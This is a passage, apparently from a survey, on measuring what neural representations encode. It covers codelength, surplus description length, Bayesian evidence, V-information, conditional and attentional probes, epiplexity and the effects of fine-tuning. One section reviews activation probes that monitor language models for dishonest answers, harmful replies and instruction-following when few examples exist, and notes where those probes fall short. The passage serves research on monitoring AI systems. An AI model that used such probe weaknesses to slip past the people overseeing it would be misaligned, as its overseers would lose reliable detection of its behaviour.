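| 20 | 90% | 81% | 9.4 bits | 19.1 bits |
| 30 | 90% | almost 100% | 14.1 bits | 20.0 bits |
| 50 | 90% | almost 100% | 23.4 bits | 20.0 bits |

The raw bits overtake on accuracy at 22 examples but on codelength only at 43. Between those points, the two measures pick different representations.

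The result also depends on the probe. Gaussian elimination solves the equations, but if the rule involves at least two positions, a linear probe on the raw bits stays at chance however many examples it gets. With linear probes, the noisy label would rank above the raw bits at every n.

### Fixing the loss instead of the data

Whitney and colleagues propose choosing a target loss ε and measuring what it takes to reach it. The *ε sample complexity* is the smallest number of examples that achieves the target:

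εSC = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

The *surplus description length* adds up the loss above the target along the way:

SDL = Σ max(0, L(n) − ε), for n from 1 to infinity

An ordinary codelength grows without limit as labels are added if the representation leaves any uncertainty about them, because each new label takes at least H(T | R) bits on average. Subtracting the target loss ε for each label removes that growth, so the sum is finite for a probe whose loss falls to ε and stays there. Whitney and colleagues interpret this sum as the information needed to re-create a predictor with loss ε.

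In the parity example with a target loss of ε = 0.1 bits, the raw bits need 23 examples, while the noisy label never reaches the target because its loss stays at 0.47 bits. With a target of 0.5 bits, the noisy label needs no examples and the raw bits need 20. The ranking no longer depends on how much data the researcher has, but it does depend on ε. This is still an improvement if the researcher has a reason for choosing a particular ε, because dataset size is often arbitrary.

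### Handwritten digits and ELMo's layers

Whitney and colleagues tested the measures on MNIST, using the raw pixels, vectors from a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, and vectors from an autoencoder trained to compress MNIST digits to eight numbers. They then repeated Voita and Titov's part-of-speech task on ELMo. The smaller and larger datasets had 60 and 31,936 examples for MNIST, and 461 and 474,838 for ELMo. Where figures are paired, the first is for the smaller dataset. The target loss was 0.1.

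| Representation | Loss | Codelength | Surplus | Examples to reach target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: CIFAR-10 network | 0.88 / 0.05 | 123 / 2,165 | 261 | 3,395 |
| MNIST: pixels | 1.54 / 0.10 | 147 / 5,002 | 1,837 | 31,936 |
| MNIST: autoencoder | 0.70 / 0.13 | 94 / 4,898 | over 1,705 | over 31,936 |
| ELMo layer 0 | 0.75 / 0.17 | 885 / 92,403 | over 40,883 | over 474,838 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 0.74 / 0.08 | 1,009 / 52,649 | 2,765 | 237,967 |
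| ELMo layer 2 | 0.87 / 0.09 | 1,018 / 65,469 | 7,070 | 474,838 |

With 60 training digits, the autoencoder has the lowest loss and the shortest code. With 31,936, it has the highest loss, presumably because a probe can learn quickly from its eight numbers but they leave out some of what distinguishes the digits. As in the parity example, the ranking by code length lags behind the ranking by loss, and the autoencoder's code is still slightly shorter than that of the pixels.

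On ELMo, the codelength is shortest for the context-free layer 0 when the probe is trained on 461 words, and for layer 1 when it is trained on 474,838. Whitney and colleagues say that the representation with the lowest held-out loss also changes with the amount of training data. That is true for MNIST, but on ELMo layer 1 has the lowest loss at both sizes, though only by 0.01 at the smaller one.

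At the small sizes, none of the six representations reaches the target, so the new measures give only lower bounds. Whitney and colleagues consider this an advantage because it tells a researcher that it is too early to choose. But lower bounds can leave two representations unranked even with plenty of data. The autoencoder's surplus description length is above 1,705 and the pixels' is 1,837, so this measure doesn't rank them, although sample complexity does. If the target for ELMo had been 0.07, all three layers would have had only lower bounds.

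### What the new measures require

For research benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its held-out loss as ε, which guarantees that the target is achievable. For practical systems, ε can come from the system's specification. If an object detector needs to be right on 80% of video frames, the best representation is the one that reaches that accuracy with the fewest labels. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* objects that surplus description length needs an effectively unlimited supply of data and a known optimal loss, and replaces the optimal loss with the test loss achieved.

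The estimates also assume that the loss never rises as data is added. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) covers learning curves that break this assumption, and probes can break it too. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on machine-written conversations to detect whether a chatbot's reply followed the user's instruction. With training data from one of the four language models that wrote the conversations, AUROC rose to 0.778 at 80 conversations and then fell to 0.712 at 590. For a target of 0.75, the sample complexity would be 80, even though probes trained on 170 or more conversations missed the target. Whitney and colleagues also assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution, which isn't true of synthetic training data.

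Both measures depend on the probe and how it is trained. Whitney and colleagues suggested combining several probes, and Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023) did so in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*. They use an online code that predicts each label with a weighted mixture of the predictions from linear probes and MLPs. The weights shift towards the probes that have been predicting well, so the mixture can rely on a linear probe for early labels and an MLP for later ones. On 19 image tasks, a ResNet-50 trained on labelled pictures ranked third of six representations with linear probes and sixth with switching, though most differences in average rank were not statistically significant. One hidden layer was usually enough for natural photographs, while tasks about distance, position or counting often needed three or more.

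### Scoring the probe and the representation together

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, propose a score that needs neither a target loss nor held-out data. They treat a representation R and a probe specification P as a single model, where P gives the probe's architecture and a prior over its weights θ. The score is the *Bayesian evidence*, the probability that the model would produce the observed labels if its weights were drawn at random from the prior:

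p(labels | R, P) = ∫ p(labels | R, θ) p(θ | P) dθ

Suppose four tokens can each take one of two tags, which makes 16 possible taggings. A rigid probe can produce only four of them, and a flexible probe can produce all 16, with each probe's possible taggings equally likely. If the correct tagging is among the four, the evidence is 1/4 for the rigid probe and 1/16 for the flexible one. If it isn't, the rigid probe's evidence is zero and the flexible probe's is still 1/16. Evidence is therefore highest for a probe that is just flexible enough to produce the correct tagging.

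Immer and colleagues calculate the evidence for linear probes and for MLPs with one or two hidden layers, adjusting the weight decay for each. They give each representation the score of its best probe, so two representations can be compared even if their best probes differ.

The negative logarithm of the evidence is a codelength, here 2 bits for the rigid probe and 4 for the flexible one. The chain rule of probability splits it into one term per label:

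−log₂ p(t₁, …, tₙ) = −Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the loss on one label for a probe that has learned from all the labels before it. The sum is the length of an online code that encodes one label at a time and uses exact Bayesian updating instead of ordinary training, so it too is an area under a curve of loss against amount of training data. Fong and Holmes (2019) prove in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* that the log evidence is equivalent to cross-validation averaged over every possible size of held-out set.

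A ranking by evidence can therefore reverse as n grows, just as a ranking by codelength can. Immer and colleagues report the average log evidence per example, which makes the numbers comparable across datasets but doesn't prevent reversals.

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a neural probe, so Immer and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the best weights found. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) points out that many separate regions of a neural network's weights may fit the data well, but the approximation counts only one. It also heavily penalises models with many parameters. Both errors would tend to lower the evidence computed for MLPs, yet MLPs usually had the highest evidence on Immer and colleagues' word-level tasks, so that finding probably isn't an artefact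 of the approximation.

### fastText and BERT on 28 tasks

Immer and colleagues used 28 tasks. Four were about English sentences or passages, such as whether one follows from another. The other 24 covered part of speech, tense, number, case and dependency labels in English, Arabic, Turkish, Marathi, German and Chinese. For these, they compared multilingual BERT with fastText and two controls, one that gives each word a fixed random vector and one that gives each example a new random vector.

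Random representations never had higher evidence than pretrained ones. Immer and colleagues overstate this result when they present it as a solution to the "nonsensical" results in which random representations had done as well as trained ones, which they attribute to overfitting. A fresh random vector contains no information about the word or its sentence, so it would score at chance in any test on held-out data. Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM does preserve the words, and it scored 93.7% on text that the probe had not trained on. Voita and Titov tested more directly whether codelength can separate trained from untrained encoders, by comparing ELMo with a copy that had random weights. The trained encoder nearly always had the shorter code.

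FastText had higher evidence than BERT for tense and for every word-level task in Turkish. BERT had higher evidence for dependency labels in every language, and for case in every language except Turkish. Immer and colleagues attribute the Turkish results to the fact that fastText builds a word's vector by adding up vectors for fragments of the word. Turkish marks grammar with chains of suffixes, as in *evlerimde* ("in my houses"), where *-ler* marks the plural and *-de* the case. Dependency labels describe a relation between two words, so context matters more for them.

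On the four English tasks, the language model T5 had the highest evidence. On two of them, a linear probe was best for every representation, and the evidence was barely higher than for random vectors. The probes may have predicted the most common answer regardless of the vectors. Immer and colleagues suspect the cause was their method of averaging all the token vectors into one.

### The representation or its value for a task?

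FastText's higher evidence for tense means that tense was easier to learn from fastText with these probes, priors and numbers of examples. It doesn't mean that BERT's vectors contain less information about tense. If each BERT vector identifies its sentence, an ideal observer could recover tense at least as well from BERT.

Immer and colleagues argue that probing and ordinary language processing have the same goal, to find the best pair of representation and probe for a task, and that the two need not be distinguished. Whitney and colleagues also start from a practitioner who wants the best representation for a task. A researcher who wants to know how BERT organises grammar is asking a different question. The probe's score is relevant to that question, because a representation that groups words by tense will make tense quick to learn, but the score depends on the probe as well as the representation.

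Lotfi and colleagues doubt that evidence is the right measure even for choosing a model. Evidence measures how probable the data were before any learning, but a practitioner wants to know how well the model will predict once trained. Early terms in the sum count as much as late ones. With 30 examples in the parity problem, the raw bits predict the label almost perfectly, yet the evidence is about 60 times higher for the noisy label. Lotfi and colleagues partly remedy this by dropping the early terms. Without the first 20 labels, encoding the remaining ten takes about 0.9 bits using the raw string and 4.7 using the noisy label, so the ranking reverses.

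*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) defends evidence by citing theorems that guarantee a model with high evidence will predict new data well if Bayesian inference is done correctly. Lotfi and colleagues reply that these guarantees do not make evidence a good way to choose among models. Their objection applies to probing when the goal is to build a tagger, because only the final predictions matter, but not when the goal is to measure how much a probe has to learn, because the mistakes it makes after seeing few examples are part of that measurement.

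### Probes trained on a handful of examples

People who monitor language models may have only a few confirmed cases of the behaviour they want to detect, so for them the most important results are those for probes trained on few examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested such probes on open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect spam emails and on Llama 3.3 70B to detect answers that contradicted the model's demonstrated beliefs.

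One study compared balanced training sets with sets that had extra negative examples, 1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty. With one to ten positive examples, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the average gains were 0.000 and 0.007. Plotting AUROC against the total number of training examples would hide this difference, because AUROC depends separately on the number of positives and the number of negatives.

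Using a language model to write enough spam emails to double the number of positive examples improved the probes about as much as adding the same number of real ones. Reaching ten or twenty times the original number this way made the probes worse, particularly when the language model had very few real emails to imitate. Among Qwen3 models of different sizes, probes on larger models tended to need fewer positive examples, though the trend wasn't perfectly steady.

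These results don't show that a handful of examples is enough for rarer and subtler misbehaviour. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the model could classify correctly. On text messages, which the probes had not trained on, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 with one to ten positives but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 0.031.

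The amount of training data doesn't always change the ranking of representations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a large set of mostly inactive features, help when data is scarce. With training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, adding probes on those features to the available options brought no meaningful improvement at any size.

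Checkervarty's learning curves cross. When the models writing the conversations were given more detailed instructions, probes for instruction-following needed 80 conversations by Llama 3.3 70B or 170 by DeepSeek-V4-Pro to reach an AUROC of 0.80. Only the probes trained on DeepSeek's conversations reached 0.90, at 590 conversations. The better source of data therefore depends on the target AUROC, as the better representation did in the parity example.

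Checkervarty measures the *half-gain size*, the number of examples at which a fitted curve has made half of its total improvement. This avoids having to choose a target, but a curve can have a small half-gain size just because it levels off early at a poor score. On Gemma 3 27B, the median half-gain size was 22 conversations for detecting high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction-following.

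Instruction-following was only a little harder to learn when the training and test conversations were of the same kind, with a half-gain size of about 11, compared with 7 for the other two properties. But its probes transferred less well to other kinds of conversation. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation scored 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.80 for instruction-following, so a probe for instruction-following needed examples of nearly every kind.

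Across 383 curves, the property and the test set accounted for 42–45% of the variation in half-gain size. The probed model, the data-writing model and the level of detail in the instructions together accounted for less than 10%. Checkervarty compared only four probed models, at one layer each, but its results suggest that sample complexity may depend more on the mix of examples than on the encoder, which would make it a less reliable way to rank encoders.

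## Usable information: what a specified reader can extract

A learning curve depends on the kind of probe and the number of training examples. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a quantity that depends only on the kind of probe. This quantity is how much the best predictor in a chosen family, V, could reduce uncertainty about a label, even if finding that predictor took unlimited data.

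### V-entropy and V-information

Each predictor in V takes a representation R and gives a probability to every possible label T. The *V-entropy* of the label given R is the lowest average loss that the family can approach:

H_V(T | R) = inf E[−log₂ f[R](T)], over all predictors f in V

Here f[R](T) is the probability that f gives to the correct label. The infimum, "inf", is the value that members of V can get as close to as one likes, even if none of them reaches it. H_V(T) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input. *V-information* is the difference:

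I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

Xu and colleagues put one condition on V, called optional ignorance. If a member of V can output given probabilities for some input, V must also contain a member that outputs those probabilities for every input. A linear probe meets this condition because its weights W can all be zero, leaving only the constants b. The condition ensures that V-information is never negative, whereas Pimentel and Cotterell's Bayesian mutual information can be.

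V-information reduces to familiar scores for some choices of V. If V contains every possible function, V-information is mutual information. If V contains linear predictions of a numerical label with normally distributed errors of fixed size, V-information is R² multiplied by the label's variance. For linear-softmax probes, the constants b can reproduce any label frequencies, so H_V(T) equals the ordinary entropy H(T) and V-information can't exceed mutual information.

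Unlike mutual information, V-information is not symmetric, so the direction of the arrow in the notation matters. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from the product. If V contains only fast algorithms, the primes have a great deal of V-information about the product, but the product has very little about the primes.

### How computation creates usable information

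Suppose someone intercepts encrypted messages and wants to know the topic of each one. With unlimited computation they could break the encryption, so the encrypted and decrypted versions have the same mutual information with the topic. Now let V be a family of ordinary text classifiers. These can often identify the topic of the plain text but can only guess from the encrypted text. Writing X for the encrypted message and t for decryption, Xu and colleagues have

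I_V(t(X) → T) > I_V(X → T) ≈ 0

The data-processing inequality rules out such an increase in mutual information, since an unlimited observer can always decrypt the message before classifying it. V-information can increase because V contains the classifiers but not the combined procedure "decrypt, then classify". An encoder such as BERT acts as t, transforming the sentence in ways that a small probe could not.

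A smaller example allows an exact calculation. Let a and b be independent fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and let the label be their exclusive-or, a xor b, which is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. The two representations are the plain pair (a, b) and the recoded pair (a xor b, b).

| a | b | Label | Plain pair | Recoded pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
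| 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

Each pair determines the other, because (a xor b) xor b equals a. Both therefore have 1 bit of mutual information with the label.

With two labels, a linear-softmax probe comes down to a single score, s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c, and gives label 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^−s). On the plain pair, the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0). The cases with label 0 thus have the same average score, m, as the cases with label 1. The loss is a convex function of the score, so averaging it over two cases can't give less than the loss at their average score. It follows that

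cross-entropy ≥ ½ log₂(1 + e^m) + ½ log₂(1 + e^−m) ≥ 1 bit

The probe reaches a loss of 1 bit by giving every case a probability of 0.5. The label's entropy is also 1 bit, so the V-information is zero.

On the recoded pair, the probe can put a weight of 2k on the first number and none on the second, with c = −k. The score is then k when the label is 1 and −k when it is 0, and the cross-entropy is log₂(1 + e^−k). That is 0.18 bits for k = 2 and 0.01 bits for k = 5. It approaches zero as k grows but never reaches it, so the definition needs an infimum rather than a minimum. The infimum here is zero, so the V-information is 1 bit. An MLP with one hidden layer can compute exclusive-or, so both pairs have 1 bit of V-information for a family of such MLPs.

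### What a probe's loss estimates

An ordinary probing experiment approximates both parts of this definition. Training searches V for the predictor with the lowest cross-entropy, and the average over held-out examples approximates the average over the whole language. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a probe's held-out cross-entropy therefore estimates V-entropy, and subtracting it from H(T) estimates V-information. Those who argue for using the strongest probe treat the same difference as a lower bound on mutual information, with a gap of unknown size. If a researcher specifies the linear-softmax family as V, a linear probe is the right one to use, because the quantity being estimated is the information a linear reader can extract.

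The estimate still contains error. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, split a probe's test loss into four parts:

test loss = H(T | R) + expressivity gap + training gap + measurement error

The expressivity gap, H_V(T | R) − H(T | R), is the extra uncertainty about T that results from the researcher's choice to restrict the reader to V. The training gap is how far the trained probe falls short of the best member of V, and the measurement error comes from the finite test set. Only the training gap and the measurement error distort an estimate of V-information. Both should be small for a linear probe with plenty of data, because training it is a convex problem.

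Usable information is harder to estimate when V is a large family. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* says that for a V the size of BERT itself, the training gap would probably be much larger than the expressivity gap. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) notes that most neural models satisfy optional ignorance if fine-tuning can change all their weights, and that an estimate then requires only two fine-tuned models, one with the input and one without. But *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which applies the measure to language models, acknowledges that training is not guaranteed to find the best predictor in such a family.

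For smaller families of predictors, Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples, provided the predictors' log-probabilities are bounded. Their theorem applies when the predictors are fitted and scored on the same examples, but probing studies score them on held-out text.

Accuracy is a coarser score than cross-entropy because it ignores the probe's confidence. Hewitt and colleagues trained linear part-of-speech probes on every layer of RoBERTa. Accuracy was 97.4% at layers 7, 8 and 9, while the V-entropy rose from 0.126 to 0.131 bits.

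Accuracy and V-information disagree more sharply in the exclusive-or example. A linear probe on the plain pair can get three of the four cases right by predicting 1 unless both bits are 0, so its accuracy is 75% even though V-information is zero. Its one mistake is on (1, 1), which necessarily gets the highest score. With scores of −1, 1, 1 and 3, the cross-entropy is 1.44 bits, worse than the 1 bit from guessing. A researcher could recover 0.31 bits by replacing the probe's probabilities with the observed frequency of each label given each prediction, but the resulting predictor is no longer a linear map followed by a softmax, so it lies outside V. Declaring V therefore includes specifying how scores become probabilities, as well as the shape of the boundary.

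### Conditional probing

Researchers often compare a layer with a baseline that lacks context. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) trained the same linear probe on a contextual layer and on the embedding layer of the language model Qwen3.8 27B, and found that the model represents more about which words a speaker emphasises than can be predicted from the words themselves. The probe on the contextual layer reached 66.7% on a three-way version of the task, but the model could not identify the emphasised words when asked directly.

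Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score can mislead. In Hewitt's sentence with "record" as both noun and verb, a probe given only the word gets 75% of the part-of-speech tags right. He imagines a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when it is not the usual one for that word, and is otherwise a vector of zeros. A probe on this representation gets 25% right. Subtracting the baseline gives −50 points, even though the representation provides exactly the part-of-speech information that the word alone lacks.

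*Conditional probing* gives the probe the baseline as well. Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on the baseline B joined to the representation R, train another on B joined to zeros, and subtract. In bits, this estimates

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

In the "record" sentence the combined probe gets everything right, so the conditional score is 25 points.

For an observer with unlimited computation, the two subtractions would agree whenever B can be computed from R, because B adds nothing to R. For V-information they can differ, because a linear probe may be unable to recover the original word vector from a late layer. The conditional figure should never be lower than the baselined one, since the combined probe can ignore B.

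Hewitt and colleagues used linear-softmax probes on ELMo, with its context-free layer 0 as the baseline. These are their results in bits:

| Property | Layer 1, baselined | Layer 2, baselined | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
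| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Hewitt and Liang had suspected that layer 1 does better on part of speech because word identity is easier to read there. Conditioning on layer 0 cuts layer 1's lead from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so word identity seems to explain about half of it. The remaining lead is small enough to treat with some care. For sentiment at layer 1, the conditional figure is below the baselined one, which is impossible in theory, so the estimates contain some error. That error is probably smaller for part of speech, which has a label for every word rather than one per sentence.

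The effect is clearer in RoBERTa, which has twelve contextual layers. Subtracting the V-entropies that Hewitt and colleagues report for part of speech gives:

| RoBERTa layer | Accuracy (%) | Baselined (bits) | Conditional (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.8 | 0.191 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 97.6 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| 8 | 97.4 | 0.207 | 0.227 |
| 12 | 96.9 | 0.175 | 0.219 |

The information gained from context falls by a fifth between layer 4 and layer 12 under the baselined measure, but by only about 3% under the conditional measure. The later layers mostly lose information that the probe could have extracted from the word alone, and keep information that came from the rest of the sentence. Conditioning also reduced the decline for dependency labels, but did not change the pattern for named entities and sentiment.

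A linear probe can't combine two inputs nonlinearly, even when it receives both. If the baseline B is b and the representation R is a, then R has 1 bit of mutual information with a xor b conditional on B, but a linear probe given both extracts none of it. What R adds to B therefore includes only the information that the specified kind of reader can extract.

### Letting the network choose the family

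The obvious objection is that the researcher chooses V. The plain pair has 0 bits or 1 bit of usable information about its label depending on that choice, which is odd if usable information is supposed to be a fact about a representation.

Hewitt accepts that this is unintuitive and suggests two ways to interpret it. We can agree that the information a network contains depends on who is trying to extract it, or we can treat each successful method as proof of a lower bound, which better methods may raise. But on the second view, ever better methods would eventually raise the bound to the mutual information, which doesn't distinguish between encoders. His stronger reply is that V is a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property. A small family is a more specific and interesting hypothesis, such as that a linear map is enough.

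*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* proposes that a probe should have the same architecture as the part of the network that will read the representation, so the researcher does not choose it. This rule calls for a linear probe only on the final layer of a network that ends in a linear map and a softmax.

Pimentel and colleagues applied the rule to attention heads, the only parts of a transformer that draw on several tokens at once. A head multiplies each token's vector r by two matrices, K and Q, and turns the products into weights:

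weight(i, j) = exp(Kr_i · Qr_j) / Σ exp(Kr_i · Qr_j′), with the sum over every position j′

Their *attentional probe* has exactly this form. Its matrices are the same size as those in the original network, but their values are new and adjusted by training. The probe gives each possible grammatical tree for a sentence a probability, which is the product of the weights of the tree's links divided by the sum of such products over all possible trees. A known theorem about graphs lets them compute this sum without listing the trees.

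An English sentence contains an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The attentional probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT (90%), 27.7 from ALBERT (89%) and 25.5 from RoBERTa (82%), in each case from a middle or somewhat later layer. It extracted far less from an untrained transformer. A more restricted probe with K equal to Q, modelled on earlier work, extracted at most 23 bits, so the earlier probes probably underestimated what an attention head could read. Results for multilingual BERT in Basque, Tamil and Turkish followed the same pattern.

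The percentages are probably somewhat too high. They are fractions of 31.2 bits, a total estimated with the best of the larger neural parsers that Pimentel and colleagues trained, and a better parser would give a larger total.

A bigger limitation is that the probe uses its own matrices, not the network's. When Pimentel and colleagues put BERT's pretrained attention weights into the same formula, no single head produced anything close to a syntax tree. They conclude that the heads *could* extract syntax, and that the amount they could extract is an upper bound on the amount they do. The bound applies to one head at a time, since several heads might each read part of a tree. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) illustrates the same gap with two systems that both have 1 bit of V-information about an outcome. One always classifies it correctly and the other is wrong half the time, because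 V-information depends on the best available predictor, not the one the system uses.

*From Representation to Readout* (2026) also takes the reader's weights from the network. At each layer of a language model, it compares what a trained linear probe can recover about the next token with what the model's own output matrix recovers from the same vector. The difference is information that is linearly decodable but not yet expressed in the prediction. The paper calls the information recovered by the output matrix "used information", but the comparison is not a causal test, because later layers may process the vector in ways that the output matrix doesn't capture.

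### Floors and ceilings for published probes

Even with V fixed, a score needs something to be compared with, such as Garg's floor from simple features of the input and ceiling from the whole input. Conditional probing as Hewitt and colleagues ran it takes its baseline from the network's embedding layer. Garg instead chooses the simple features to suit the claim under test, and he applied this to four well-known claims about what networks represent:

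- **Geography.** Gurnee and Tegmark reported that Llama-2 represents the coordinates of places. Counts of short letter sequences in the names already give an R² of 0.61 for places around the world, but the published probes recover 63–77% of the remaining headroom. For places in New York City the floor is 0.33 and the published scores are 0.22 and 0.36, so they don't show a map of the city.
- **Othello.** A list of who placed each disc, with no attempt to work out which discs have since flipped, predicts the board with 80% accuracy. The linear probe for black and white pieces got 74%. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" got 99% against a floor of 81%, so it reflects the effect of flips.
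- **Truth.** On statements about which of two numbers is larger, the wording alone gives 97–99% accuracy, so a probe has almost nothing left to show. But a floor trained on number comparisons falls to 49% on Spanish–English translations, where the probes reached 97%.
- **Users' attributes.** Chen and colleagues read a user's age, gender, education and economic status from Llama-2-Chat with 94–98% accuracy. A classifier that sees only the words of the conversation gets 92–98%. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so the scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents them.

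These comparisons are most useful for spotting claims that a probe's score cannot support. A score below the floor doesn't prove the information is missing, because Garg's floors come from both linear and nonlinear predictors, while some of the published probes are linear.

With V-information, an encoder can make more information usable than was usable in the raw input, as decryption does. A ceiling estimated by training limited predictors on the raw input may therefore be too low. Garg avoids this problem for the language models by setting the ceiling to 1, so any error in the ceiling can only make the recovered share of the headroom look too small.

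### Structure and noise for a limited observer

V-entropy measures how much uncertainty the best reader is left with, but not how complicated that reader has to be. One labelling might follow a short rule and another might need a long table of exceptions, yet both could leave 0.2 bits of uncertainty. Description length counts both the reader's complexity and the remaining uncertainty. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses description length to separate the two for an observer with limited computation.

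They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and pick the one that gives the shortest total description:

P* = the program that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

|P| is the program's length in bits. The length of the winning program, |P*|, is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure that such an observer can find. The other term, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random. A conditional version describes labels for someone who already has the inputs, which is the situation of a probe.

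Experiments with cellular automata show that time-bounded entropy and epiplexity can differ. Each automaton is a row of 64 cells that are on or off, and a fixed rule updates every cell from its own state and its two neighbours'. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the row after 48 updates, given the starting row. Under rule 15 the loss fell quickly and levelled off, so there was little structure to learn and little randomness left. Under rule 30 the loss never improved, which means high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, and epiplexity was high. The starting row determines the final row exactly under all three rules, so the final row's conditional entropy given the starting row is always zero and doesn't distinguish the rules.

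Finzi and colleagues criticize V-entropy for capturing only the random part, and for limiting the computation needed to run a predictor but not the computation needed to find it. The best predictor in V might therefore be one that no feasible training would reach. Their time limit covers both kinds of computation. Ignoring the computation needed for training matters little for a linear probe, because finding a near-optimal one takes little computation, but it matters more when V contains whole language models.

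In practice, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from a training run as the area between the loss curve and its final level, a method they call heuristic. Voita and Titov used the same subtraction to calculate the probe's share of an online code. A stricter method trains a student network on examples generated by a teacher and counts the bits needed to convey those examples. It takes two to ten times as long and usually gives a figure several times smaller, though the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method gives a signal that takes little compute and could guide a network's training from one batch to the next.

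Finzi and colleagues use epiplexity to compare training data, where a high value is desirable because it means a network has more to learn. For a probe, a low value is better. If the labels have high epiplexity given a representation, the probe has to supply a lot of structure that the encoder's vectors don't make readily available.

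## Linear probes on fine-tuned encoders

Most of the probes described so far used vectors from encoders whose weights had not changed since pretraining. People often fine-tune an encoder before they use it, which changes its vectors. Mosbach and colleagues found that a change in a linear probe's performance after fine-tuning does not reliably show that the encoder has learned or forgotten something.

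### Three encoders and four fine-tuning tasks

They started with the 12-layer versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and fine-tuned separate copies of each on four tasks:

- **CoLA:** judging whether a sentence is grammatical.
- **SST-2:** judging whether a film review is favourable.
- **RTE:** judging whether one sentence follows from another.
- **SQuAD:** finding the answer to a question in a paragraph.

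They then froze each copy and trained logistic regression probes on every layer. The probes were trained to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped (*bigram-shift*), whether a random noun or verb had replaced the original one (*semantic-odd-man-out*), and whether the sentence's two clauses were in the wrong order (*coordination-inversion*).

These probes need one vector per sentence, but an encoder produces one per token. Mosbach and colleagues tried both using only the first token's vector and averaging the vectors of all the tokens. The first token is a special marker added before every sentence, and its final-layer vector is usually the input to the classifier during fine-tuning.

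The choice made a large difference. This table shows the change in RoBERTa's bigram-shift accuracy after fine-tuning, in percentage points, averaged over layers 7 to 12. The numbers of weight updates are estimated from the paper's dataset sizes, batch size and number of epochs.

| Fine-tuning task | Training examples | Updates | First token | Mean of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 8,600 | 800 | +5.35 | +1.74 |
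| SST-2 | 67,000 | 2,100 | −7.22 | −4.87 |
| RTE | 2,500 | 230 | +0.44 | −1.32 |
| SQuAD | 87,000 | 8,200 | −4.33 | −3.09 |

BERT and ALBERT also gained from CoLA and lost from SST-2, and the changes in lower layers were generally smaller.

Two-thirds of RoBERTa's gain from fine-tuning on CoLA disappears when the probe reads the mean of the token vectors instead of the first token's vector. The first-token scores alone are therefore not enough to conclude that CoLA taught RoBERTa about word order or that SST-2 made it forget. Mosbach and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned encoders' first-token scores were very rarely higher than the scores from averaging the pretrained encoder's vectors.

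Coordination-inversion shows the same problem. Fine-tuning on RTE raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 3.27 points when the probe used the first token and lowered it by 0.48 points when the probe used the mean over tokens. RoBERTa's pretraining had no sentence-level task, so little in it trained the first token to summarise the sentence before fine-tuning did.

The drops in accuracy don't depend on the first token in this way. Fine-tuning on SST-2 lowered bigram-shift accuracy in all three encoders, whether the probe used the first token or the mean. On coordination-inversion, it lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 0.63 points with the first token and 3.83 with the mean, perhaps because accuracy with the first token was lower to begin with.

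### What attention and perplexity add

To explain the gains, Mosbach and colleagues measured the entropy of each token's attention weights. This entropy is zero when all the weight is on one token and 4 bits when it is spread evenly over 16 tokens.

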